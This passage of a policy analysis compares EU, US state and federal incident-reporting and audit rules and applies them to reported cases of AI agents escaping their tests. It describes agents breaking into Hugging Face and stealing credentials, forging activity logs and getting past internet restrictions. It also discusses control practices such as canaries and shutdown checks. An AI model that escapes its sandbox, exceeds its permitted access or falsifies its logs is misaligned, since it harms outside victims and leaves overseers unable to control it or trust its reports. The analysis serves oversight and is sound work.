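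An AI developer has no corresponding duty when its agent discovers a flaw in someone else's product, even though the developer's logs may hold the only record of how the agent got in. Sorena's *FAQ item index* points to Article 15, under which anyone may voluntarily report a flaw to the CSIRT. The CSIRT must inform the manufacturer without undue delay if the flaw is being actively exploited.

### Finance and American infrastructure: DORA and CIRCIA

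Banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) instead of NIS2's reporting rules, and report major IT incidents to their financial supervisor. The first report is due within four hours of the firm classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after the firm became aware of it. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of the first, and a final report within a month of the intermediate one. These are the shortest deadlines of all, but a firm that is slow to classify an incident can take most of the first day to report it.

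The United States doesn't yet have a comparable duty in force across sectors. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, but companies don't have to report incidents under it until the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issues a final rule. CISA sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and the review was still under way on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the rule's expected effective date.

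CISA's 2024 proposal would require about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors to report a substantial incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it had occurred, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). Information technology is one of the sectors, so the rule could cover a company like Hugging Face if it is too big to count as a small business. National Law Review describes the trigger as an event that "actually jeopardizes" an information system or the information on it "without lawful authority". An incident in which an agent gains administrator control of a live server and steals credentials would seem to qualify.

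The proposal would also require victims to keep records of a reported incident for two years, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026). This could be important after an attack by an agent, because the source may not be known for months. Nobody publicly linked the RubyGems attack to OpenAI for four months, and a victim without such a duty might have deleted its logs by then.

### One break-in, hour by hour

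In this hypothetical case, an AI developer runs a hacking test in May 2027. Its agent escapes, uses an unknown flaw in a German vendor's file-transfer software and reaches the customer records of an Italian electricity supplier.

- **Monday 10 May, 02:00.** The agent breaks in and copies the records of 80,000 customers.
- **Monday, 08:00.** The supplier's security staff discover the copying.
- **Monday, 14:00.** The supplier sends its logs to the vendor, which confirms that the intruder came in through its software.
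- **Monday 17 May, 12:00.** The vendor releases a fix.
- **Tuesday 18 May, 10:00.** The developer finds the supplier's records among files that its agent had stored.

The table covers a case in which NIS2 applies to the supplier, the incident is significant under NIS2, the lost data puts customers at some risk, and each company reports on the last permitted day. In this case, the AI Act also applies to the model, the developer has signed the Code of Practice, and the break-in is a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code.

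| Deadline | Time since break-in | Who reports | Report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 11 May, 08:00 | 30 hours | Supplier | NIS2 early warning | Italian CSIRT |
| Tuesday 11 May, 14:00 | 36 hours | Vendor | Cyber Resilience Act early warning | German CSIRT and ENISA |
| Thursday 13 May, 08:00 | 78 hours | Supplier | NIS2 notification | Italian CSIRT |
| Thursday 13 May, 08:00 | 78 hours | Supplier | GDPR notification | Italian data protection authority |
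| Thursday 13 May, 14:00 | 84 hours | Vendor | Cyber Resilience Act notification | German CSIRT and ENISA |
| Sunday 23 May | 13 days | AI developer | First AI Act report | AI Office |
| Monday 31 May | 21 days | Vendor | Cyber Resilience Act final report | German CSIRT and ENISA |
| Sunday 13 June | 34 days | Supplier | NIS2 final report | Italian CSIRT |

The supplier must also tell its customers without undue delay if the risk to them is high. If the victim were a bank that classified the incident as major at 11:00 on Monday, its first report under DORA would be due by 15:00 that day. An American electricity company that recognised the breach at 08:00 on Monday would have until 08:00 on Thursday to tell CISA, if the CIRCIA rule had taken effect in its proposed form.

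By the time the developer finds the records, the supplier and the vendor have filed five reports between them without being able to identify the model. The developer's report goes to the AI Office, and Article 55 doesn't require the developer to tell the victim. If nobody does, the supplier will describe the intruder as unknown in its final report of 13 June, three weeks after the AI Office learned the intruder's identity.

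If the model were an unreleased research prototype, the developer might not have to report to anyone, depending on how one reads the AI Act's exclusion for testing. The supplier and the vendor would still have the same deadlines.

### What the victim can't report

The victim's reporting duties fill several gaps in AI law. They apply to break-ins by unreleased models and by small models that anyone can download, such as those that powered the Toronto researchers' worm. The first report also arrives sooner, in this example after 30 hours instead of 13 days. The vendor's report leads to a fix that protects its other customers, which the AI Office could not arrange by regulating the model.

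But a victim sees only what happened on its own systems. It can describe the commands the intruder ran, but it doesn't know which model wrote them or why. The explanation may be in the model's reasoning records (the text it produces while working out its next step), which only the developer or its evaluator has. A CSIRT that thinks the intruder is human may also give the wrong advice, for example because it wrongly expects a ransom demand.

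The victim also cannot find out whether the same model did the same thing in other test runs. Anthropic could find out only by searching its own test records. If a single developer's agents attacked companies in Italy, Spain and Poland, three CSIRTs could each receive a complete report and still not realise that the cases were connected. National authorities send summaries to ENISA, but only every three months and with anonymised, aggregated data, which is too slow and too general to link the cases.

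On 9 November 2026, CISA added standard terms for attackers' techniques to its voluntary reporting form, partly to spot links between incidents that look unrelated, according to MeriTalk. The forms for two break-ins by the same agents might then list similar techniques, though CISA would still need the developer's records to identify the agents.

The indicators of compromise in a NIS2 notification look more useful for that. If the Italian CSIRT had passed the intruder's network addresses to the main AI developers on 13 May, the developer responsible could have searched its logs and recognised its agent five days earlier. NIS2's reporting rules don't oblige CSIRTs to pass on addresses in this way.

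### The proposed single entry point

The supplier in the example has to describe the same break-in to two authorities on the same morning. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single entry point, run by ENISA, where a company could file one report that would reach every authority concerned. According to Mondaq's *EU Proposes Sweeping Reforms To The GDPR*, it would cover reports under NIS2, the GDPR, DORA and two narrower laws, one on digital identity services and one on critical entities.

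France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden objected to an EU-level portal. Their paper, *Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026), argues that it would only make reporting more complex and disrupt the way national authorities already handle notifications. On 21 October 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, agreed instead on a national entry point in each country, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (2026). ENISA would run an information site. Under an earlier draft from May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), that site would tell companies which reports they owe and direct them to the right national portal, but could not accept reports.

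The Council also wants to relax Article 33 of the GDPR. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), companies would have to notify the authority only of breaches likely to pose a high risk to people, and would have 96 hours to do it. The supplier would then have until Friday morning to notify the authority under the GDPR, and might not have to at all if the records held nothing more sensitive than addresses. DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's association, goes further in *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026) and asks for deadlines to run only once a company has confirmed the incident. That would reward companies for investigating agent break-ins slowly.

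It is uncertain whether the entry points would take AI Act reports. The Commission's proposal didn't list these reports, and DIGITALEUROPE asked for their inclusion in February 2026. The Council of the EU's May draft still named only the original five laws. The title of the Council's October mandate, *Digital Omnibus*, includes the AI Act among the laws to amend, but the amendment may not concern incident reports. Lewis Silkin describes the national entry points as being for cyber and data incidents, which suggests AI Act reports would remain separate.

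Adding AI Act reports to the national portals looks feasible. Reports on general-purpose models go to the AI Office in Brussels, but the May draft already has the portals forwarding one type of report to the Commission. Any change is some way off. Negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament adopts its position, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). Under the May draft, companies also wouldn't have to use the portals until at least 18 months after the law enters into force.

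Even a portal that accepted AI Act reports would mainly save paperwork for a company that owes several reports. In the example, the supplier, the vendor and the developer would still file separately, and the developer's report would arrive ten days after the supplier's notification. Someone would have to notice that both described the same break-in. The authorities could make the reports easier to match by giving each incident a reference number and asking AI developers to list the organisations and network addresses that their agents had reached.

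## Reporting and audit duties in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois define a reportable AI incident in almost identical words. The definition covers both released and unreleased models, so the states largely avoid the EU's difficulty with research models. But most parts of the definition require a death, an injury or enormous damage, which an agent that breaks into a company's servers rarely causes. Only California's law was in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

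### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 covers "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations or have begun training one intended to exceed that figure. A foundation model is a general-purpose model trained on broad data. Under the law's text in AGORA's archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year, so a small laboratory owned by a big company can count as large.

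A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a sufficiently large training run. It is less clear when the model becomes a "frontier model", because the definition refers to one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. That could matter for an incident like OpenAI's on 20 September, in which an agent got past its internet restrictions during training. If the run had used only half the planned computing power, OpenAI could argue that no frontier model was involved yet.

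Large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. Among other things, the framework must describe how the company responds to critical safety incidents and manages catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". The quoted phrase describes the OpenAI incidents well. But the law doesn't prescribe what the company must do about the risk, and the company can be fined for breaking its own framework, so it has a reason to promise little.

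Every three months, large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services (OES), the state's disaster agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. A company may set a different reasonable schedule by telling the OES in writing. These summaries are confidential. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, legislators removed the internal-use assessments from the public disclosure requirements while the bill was under discussion.

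For OpenAI's internal research model, the summaries are probably more useful than the incident reports because they can reach the state before anything goes wrong, even if the model is never released. But the OES sees only a summary of the company's own assessment, and SB 53 gives it no express power to test the model.

### The four critical safety incidents

A frontier developer of any size must report a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

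1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".

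Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

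Loss of control therefore counts under the third limb only if at least one person dies or is injured. If an escaped agent disabled an ambulance dispatch system and one patient's condition worsened as a result, the developer would probably have to report it. If the agent instead copied the private files of 10,000 companies, the third limb wouldn't apply.

The legislature chose this narrow scope deliberately. Its analysis lists a change that limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". SB 53's whistleblower provisions still have a broader version of the first limb, which includes property damage as well as death and injury. That version helps determine which employees the law protects, but it doesn't expand what the developer must report.

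### Deadlines and penalties in California

The developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the OES. The report gives the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. SB 53 doesn't define "discovering", so a company could claim that it discovered the incident only when its investigation ended.

If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which could be the police. The deadline applies only if the incident already qualifies as a critical safety incident. If an agent has taken over the controls of a chemical plant but hasn't yet hurt anyone, the third limb, read literally, doesn't cover it, so the 24-hour duty doesn't apply unless the agent also met the fourth limb by deceiving its developer. A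 sensible company would call the police anyway, but this is a strange gap in a provision meant to give early warning.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to report an incident, breaks its own framework or makes certain false statements. The legislature reduced that maximum from $10 million. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, $1 million is 0.005% of revenue, while the EU's maximum fine is 3%. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty section doesn't apply to them.

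### Did the Hugging Face breach qualify?

The breach doesn't meet the first criterion. OpenAI's agents took credentials, private data and code, but nobody has reported that they stole a frontier model's weights, and nobody was hurt.

The agents' conduct fits the second limb, but the amount of harm does not. They carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded OpenAI's control, which are two of the three ways the law says a catastrophe can arise. However, the known damage is far below the $1 billion threshold. Hugging Face could count stolen code toward that total, because the law defines property to include intangible property, but not a fall in the value of its shares.

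The definition describes the risk by the size of the harm, so a risk of 50 casualties hasn't materialised when an agent copies four repositories. One could argue that the risk materialised when the agents escaped, so that any resulting harm counts, however small. That reading would make the limb much more useful, but it is hard to reconcile with the definition.

The third limb fails for lack of an injury, even though the agents were plainly out of OpenAI's control for several days.

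Only the fourth limb is worth arguing about, because it doesn't require actual harm. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, METR found that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their activity logs. Forging a log is a deceptive technique, and logs are a normal way to monitor an agent. But if the agents forged them only to improve their test scores, OpenAI could say that they weren't trying to subvert its monitoring.

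The exclusion for evaluations probably doesn't help OpenAI. "This behavior" refers to deceiving the developer, so the exclusion covers tests in which researchers deliberately tempt a model to lie or to disable a monitor. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. KQED similarly notes that the models were told to hack, but not to break into another company's servers. California's exclusion is much narrower than the EU's, which covers research and testing before release in general.

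The hardest condition is that the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI could argue that its agents copied some data while trying to work out how a test was scored, which falls far short of $1 billion in damage. Others could respond that the condition concerns what an incident shows about future risk, and that hundreds of agents breaking into live servers and forging their own logs show a lot about it. The second reading fits the word "demonstrates" better, but the law doesn't say how large the increase must be or who decides.

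According to GovAI, California officials didn't think a report was mandatory. They were clearly right about the first three limbs, but the fourth gave OpenAI at least enough reason to file a short report and let the OES judge.

The other incidents fit the fourth limb less well. Anthropic's models got out through an internet connection that a misconfiguration had left open, which doesn't require deceiving anyone. OpenAI's agents were doing ordinary tasks when they shared ways around the company's restrictions on the German-language wiki, so the exclusion for evaluations wouldn't apply. But they posted on a public page, and it would be hard to show that their posts made a catastrophe materially more likely.

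### What California knows, and how it responded

The published accounts don't show whether OpenAI filed a report with the OES, voluntarily or otherwise. The public can't easily find out, because SB 53 exempts these reports from the state's public records law. State lawmakers told Mission Local it was "unclear" whether AI companies were following the law.

From 1 January 2027, the OES must send the governor and legislature an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The OES need not include the Hugging Face breach in the first report if it wasn't a critical safety incident. The Department of Technology must also recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This duty doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which the breach called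 into question.

Members of the public can also report incidents, so Hugging Face could have reported this one to the OES once it knew whose agents were responsible. The OES must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public.

SB 53 also protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general about a violation, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must let these employees report concerns internally and anonymously, and give them monthly updates. An on-call engineer who thought OpenAI should have stopped testing in June might have qualified, but a contractor would not have, because the legislature removed contractors from these protections.

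State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his broader bill, SB 1047. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Wiener considers the narrower approach a mistake. He told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident because the bill could be triggered in several ways. Wiener has an interest in defending his vetoed bill, but the legislature's record supports his general point that the final law covers less.

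OpenAI also said in August that California should amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards", as quoted in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026). The company had previously opposed the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

On 4 September, Wiener and two of the legislators behind the New York and Illinois laws, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, called on AI companies to establish an industry-wide safety pact (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026). Their appeal to the companies suggests the limits of their three laws, none of which clearly required a report on the breach. California followed on 18 November with recommendations for new legislation, including safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies (Varona,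 *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, 2026).

### New York's amended RAISE Act

New York's law looks much like California's because Governor Kathy Hochul insisted on it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) says that she reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its entire text with California's. She and Bores settled on a mixture of the two texts. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

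IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the original RAISE Act would have allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final maximums are $1 million and $3 million, so older summaries of the act can be badly out of date.

The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's compute and revenue thresholds and the same four-part definition of a critical safety incident. If it had been in force in July, the analysis of the Hugging Face breach would have been the same, provided that OpenAI had developed, deployed or operated the model at least partly in New York.

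New York's reporting period is 72 hours, much shorter than California's, and a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough to start it. If the breach had qualified and OpenAI first had grounds for that belief on 20 July, its report would have been due on 23 July in New York and 4 August in California.

Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which otherwise supervises banks and insurers. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with this office and pay a share of its costs before they may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement lists the company's main owners and three contact people, and the company must renew it every two years or when something material changes. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. Having the contacts on file could save the office time after an escape.

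The act also lets the office make rules, including additional reporting requirements that would "facilitate safety and transparency". This may be its most important difference from California's law. The office can't change the four limbs, but it could arguably require separate reports on agents that leave their test environments without hurting anyone. A developer might challenge such a rule in court, arguing that the legislature had already decided which incidents were serious enough to report.

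The act doesn't expressly address an incident that happens in 2026 but is discovered after the law takes effect. Such a case could easily arise if discovery is as slow as it was at RubyGems.

### Illinois and its compulsory audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, two days before OpenAI's agents escaped. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as enacted, has the same thresholds and four limbs. Developers must report to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.

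Illinois law sets the threshold for property damage at $1 billion, and only the part of the duty on deception covers incidents that haven't yet caused harm. Capitol News Illinois makes the law sound much broader by putting the threshold at $1 million and describing the duty as covering incidents that "could cause harm".

Registration begins on 1 January 2027, but Illinois law doesn't require large developers to have a framework until 1 January 2028. The annual audits start on that date or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

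The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result. The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, but it can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies.

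The auditor then reports whether the company has "substantially complied", explains any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

In a case like OpenAI's, an auditor could compare the company's framework with what its staff did after each warning. If the framework required staff to suspend a test after a serious alert and they let it continue, the auditor should record a deviation. The attorney general could then seek a penalty for violating the framework, even though the escape wasn't reportable. If the framework had no rule about alerts, the same conduct could pass the audit.

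The audit checks compliance with "this Section", which contains the rules on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. The duty to report incidents is in another section, so it is unclear whether an auditor must check that the company reported the incidents it had to. The drafters may not have intended this gap, because elsewhere the act refers to audits of "critical safety incident reporting". The auditor can at least examine how the company follows its own procedures for identifying incidents.

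### California's rules for auditors

Newsom signed two bills on auditing on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates state-designated auditors called independent verification organisations. By 1 January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for designation, which include technical expertise and independence from the companies they assess, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The agency must also set procedures for removing an organisation that misrepresents its work, has a conflict of interest or has cybersecurity lapses.

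That last ground is relevant to agent tests, where an evaluator's lapse can expose outsiders. But SB 813 concerns organisations that assess risks and controls, and doesn't set rules for building a test environment. An evaluator like Irregular could keep running hacking tests without seeking designation.

Under SB 813, audits are voluntary for developers. The main incentive to get one is its value in court, where an audit performed to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that an AI system caused harm. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI, for instance, OpenAI could present such an audit as evidence that it had taken care, and Hugging Face could respond that the agents still escaped.

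The second bill, AB 1405, requires a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell or conduct the audits the bill covers, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). People will be able to report an auditor's misconduct to the agency, which can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

The auditor independence rules became weaker as the bill progressed. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final digest mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job while taking part in the audit. An auditor could therefore apply for a job at OpenAI the day after signing a favourable report on the company. The ban on relationships that would impair independence may catch the worst cases, but it is hard to prove that an auditor hoped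 for a job during the audit.

The Business Software Alliance (2025), a trade group, opposed an earlier version of AB 1405. MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026) quotes Newsom as saying that the scale of the technology requires "sustained action from every level of government".

California will regulate auditors, but it won't require developers to use them. Illinois does require this, though it keeps no register of auditors. Its first audits can begin on the day California's criteria are due, a year before California's register has to open.

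### The three states compared

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Model threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Reportable incidents | Four limbs | Same four limbs | Same four limbs |
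| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | Same | Same |
| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the agency accepts |
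| Registration | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Outside audit | Voluntary | None required | Every year |
| Maximum penalty for large developers | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| State's first annual incident report | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

### Do three laws mean three times the work?

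Levi and colleagues describe the Illinois law as an addition to an emerging patchwork of state AI laws. A developer with customers across the country would rather deal with one regulator, because each new state law adds a form, a fee and an office that might interpret the same words differently.

According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), all three states use the same core template, and Illinois's law closely follows the other two in its definitions, thresholds and structure.

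Reporting an incident to three states instead of one seems to add little work. Suppose that at 09:00 on Monday 1 March 2027 a developer learns that its escaped agent has caused an injury. Reports to New York and Illinois are due by 09:00 on Thursday 4 March, and the report to California is due by 16 March. All three states require the date, a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies, so the developer can write one report by Thursday and send it to all four recipients.

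Only Illinois requires an audit. Under SB 813, California's agency must accept audits prepared for substantially similar requirements where practicable, so a company should be able to reuse an Illinois audit there. New York and Illinois both divide their administrative costs among registered developers, of whom there may be few.

A more serious problem is that the states could disagree about the fourth limb. If New York's office decided that forged logs demonstrate increased catastrophic risk and California's kept to its view of the Hugging Face breach, a developer would have to report the same incident in New York but not in California. Developers could avoid this problem by reporting to both states.

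### The dispute over federal pre-emption

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can bar states from regulating a subject at all. This is called pre-emption. Supporters of a single federal rule want Congress to pre-empt state laws on frontier AI. The original version of the FRONTIER Act would have pre-empted new state duties on incident reporting.

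The White House has also sought to limit state AI laws without Congress. Its executive order relies on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding, IAPP reports. The order can't repeal a state law by itself. To block a law, the Justice Department would have to persuade a court that it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. The threat of funding cuts puts pressure on state legislators even if the law is valid.

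The states mainly reply that no adequate federal law exists to replace theirs. According to the Daily Herald, Pritzker said that Congress and the president ought to pass similar legislation but have been unwilling. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, made the same argument for that bill, saying that Washington is "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's safety risks. This is a good answer to a proposal that would remove the state rules without replacing them, but it would be much weaker if Congress passed a law with its own reporting and audit duties.

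Supporters also argue that the states are already creating uniformity, and Capitol News Illinois reports the view that their laws effectively set a national standard. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, suggested that coordination between California and New York could help the laws withstand a federal challenge. Coordination helps politically, because similar laws weaken the complaint about a patchwork, but it offers little legal protection, because Congress can override state laws whether or not they match.

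California and Illinois accept part of the case for uniformity themselves, since both laws stop their own cities and counties from regulating frontier developers.

All three laws allow federal rules to replace at least some state requirements. California and New York may let developers follow a federal incident reporting rule instead of the state's if it is at least substantially equivalent, though New York would still require copies of the reports. In Illinois, compliance with a designated federal standard can satisfy the whole act. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the federal requirements must match the state's on incident reports, catastrophic risk and independent audits. A federal law without audits would therefore not qualify, but Congress could still pre-empt the Illinois law outright.

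SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If a defence contract forbade a developer to disclose anything about a model, the developer might not have to report an incident involving that model to the OES.

If Congress overrode the state laws, California would lose less incident reporting than the dispute suggests, because its officials didn't think SB 53 covered the largest agent breach so far. It would be harder to replace the internal-use summaries, the penalties for breaking a published framework and Illinois's audits, all of which apply to what a developer does before an agent has hurt anyone.

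## The US federal government, the United Kingdom and Australia

The US federal government, the United Kingdom and Australia have no law in force that specifically requires developers to evaluate frontier models or report escaped agents. They rely on voluntary testing and on general laws about hacking, privacy and consumer protection. In June 2026 one of OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government health portal, and the company took almost three months to tell the government. Australian ministers now plan to legislate, and two committees in the British Parliament want the UK to do the same.

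### Voluntary testing in the United States

The US federal government tests frontier models mainly through a small centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements that gave the centre access to their major new models before and after release.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) this autumn. On 29 September President Trump ordered officials to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

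CAISSI has stopped publishing its regular safety assessments and has no permanent head, according to HeadTopics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*. Its staff have been reporting informally to a White House office, and critics fear that officials could soften findings to favour the industry. CAISSI's annual budget of $10 million would cover less than three weeks of OpenAI's search for misbehaviour in its agents' past runs, which the company says costs more than $500,000 a day, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

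The methods are also immature. Sayash Kapoor, an incoming professor at Berkeley, told reporters that earlier tests of agents checked only the final outcome, such as whether the agent had booked a flight. An agent that hacked a website to find the right answer would pass such a test. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a set of 600 chemistry questions produced by CAISSI's partnership with the company Scale AI. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train their models on them. The questions can help show whether a model gives dangerous advice, but not whether an agent stays in its sandbox.

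In June, Trump also ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release. The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised the scheme, but did not disclose the document setting it out, the tests or the start date (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). It had still not published the document in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Without the document, outsiders can't check whether a company has followed the scheme.

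### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and executives from six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised four layers of control:

- **Internal controls** to monitor models during training and deployment, and to stop them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems.
- **An internal team** to check that the controls work and fix any problems.
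- **An external auditor or evaluator** to assess the same controls independently.
- **A board committee** to oversee the controls and receive reports.

The first layer describes the 2026 incidents better than most of the binding laws do, and it explicitly covers training, when the EU's AI Act may not apply. But the accord creates no legal duty, and Trump called it "self-policing". None of the four layers requires a company to tell the government or a victim about an incident.

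The auditor's role is also vague. Kumari reports in *US AI accord* that the accord names no common auditor or testing method and leaves the companies to agree on standards at regular meetings. One company could hire a firm to read its policies while another hired hackers to attack its sandbox, and both would have kept their promise. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece in Fortune, Desai (2026) asks who audits the AI auditors. The question is fair, but she runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and could gain from stricter rules.

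### A federal definition of a control incident

On 16 October, CAISSI, the National Security Agency and CISA, the cybersecurity agency, published ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test highly capable agents. Their definition of a "control incident" fits escaped agents well. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that they define it as an incident in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it.

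The definition doesn't require an injury, a minimum amount of damage or a released model. OpenAI told its agents to hack, but not to hack Hugging Face, so the July breach qualifies. The training run of 20 September probably does too, because the agent got past OpenAI's limits on internet access. A company could still dispute whether an action was "significant".

Several of the practices address failures seen in the 2026 cases. Operators should let agents connect only to approved addresses and plant "canaries", decoys that reveal when an agent has gone where it shouldn't. After an incident, they should preserve the test environment as far as an investigation requires. Before restarting agents, they should confirm that the monitoring, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work, and senior leaders should be satisfied that the risk is acceptable. Both checks would have been useful before OpenAI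 resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

The agencies ask companies to share details of control incidents and near misses with CAISSI and the National Security Agency. Reporting is voluntary unless another law requires it.

### Federal inquiries and pending bills

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. An FTC official confirmed the inquiry on 30 September, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, so the breach can't have prompted it. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, which might include a developer that makes false claims about its safeguards. Consumer protection law fits the victims of an escaped agent less well, because they may never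 have been the developer's customers.

In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened a separate inquiry into OpenAI over the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). Both inquiries could reveal internal records, but neither requires companies to report future incidents.

Bills in Congress would create such a duty, but none has become law. The trigger in the FRONTIER Act will be unsettled until its revised text appears. CISA's pending cyber reporting rule is closer to taking effect, but it would require the victim to report rather than the developer.

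### How the UK's institute gets access

The UK's AI Security Institute also depends on agreements with developers for access to models before release. In October, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said the institute was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

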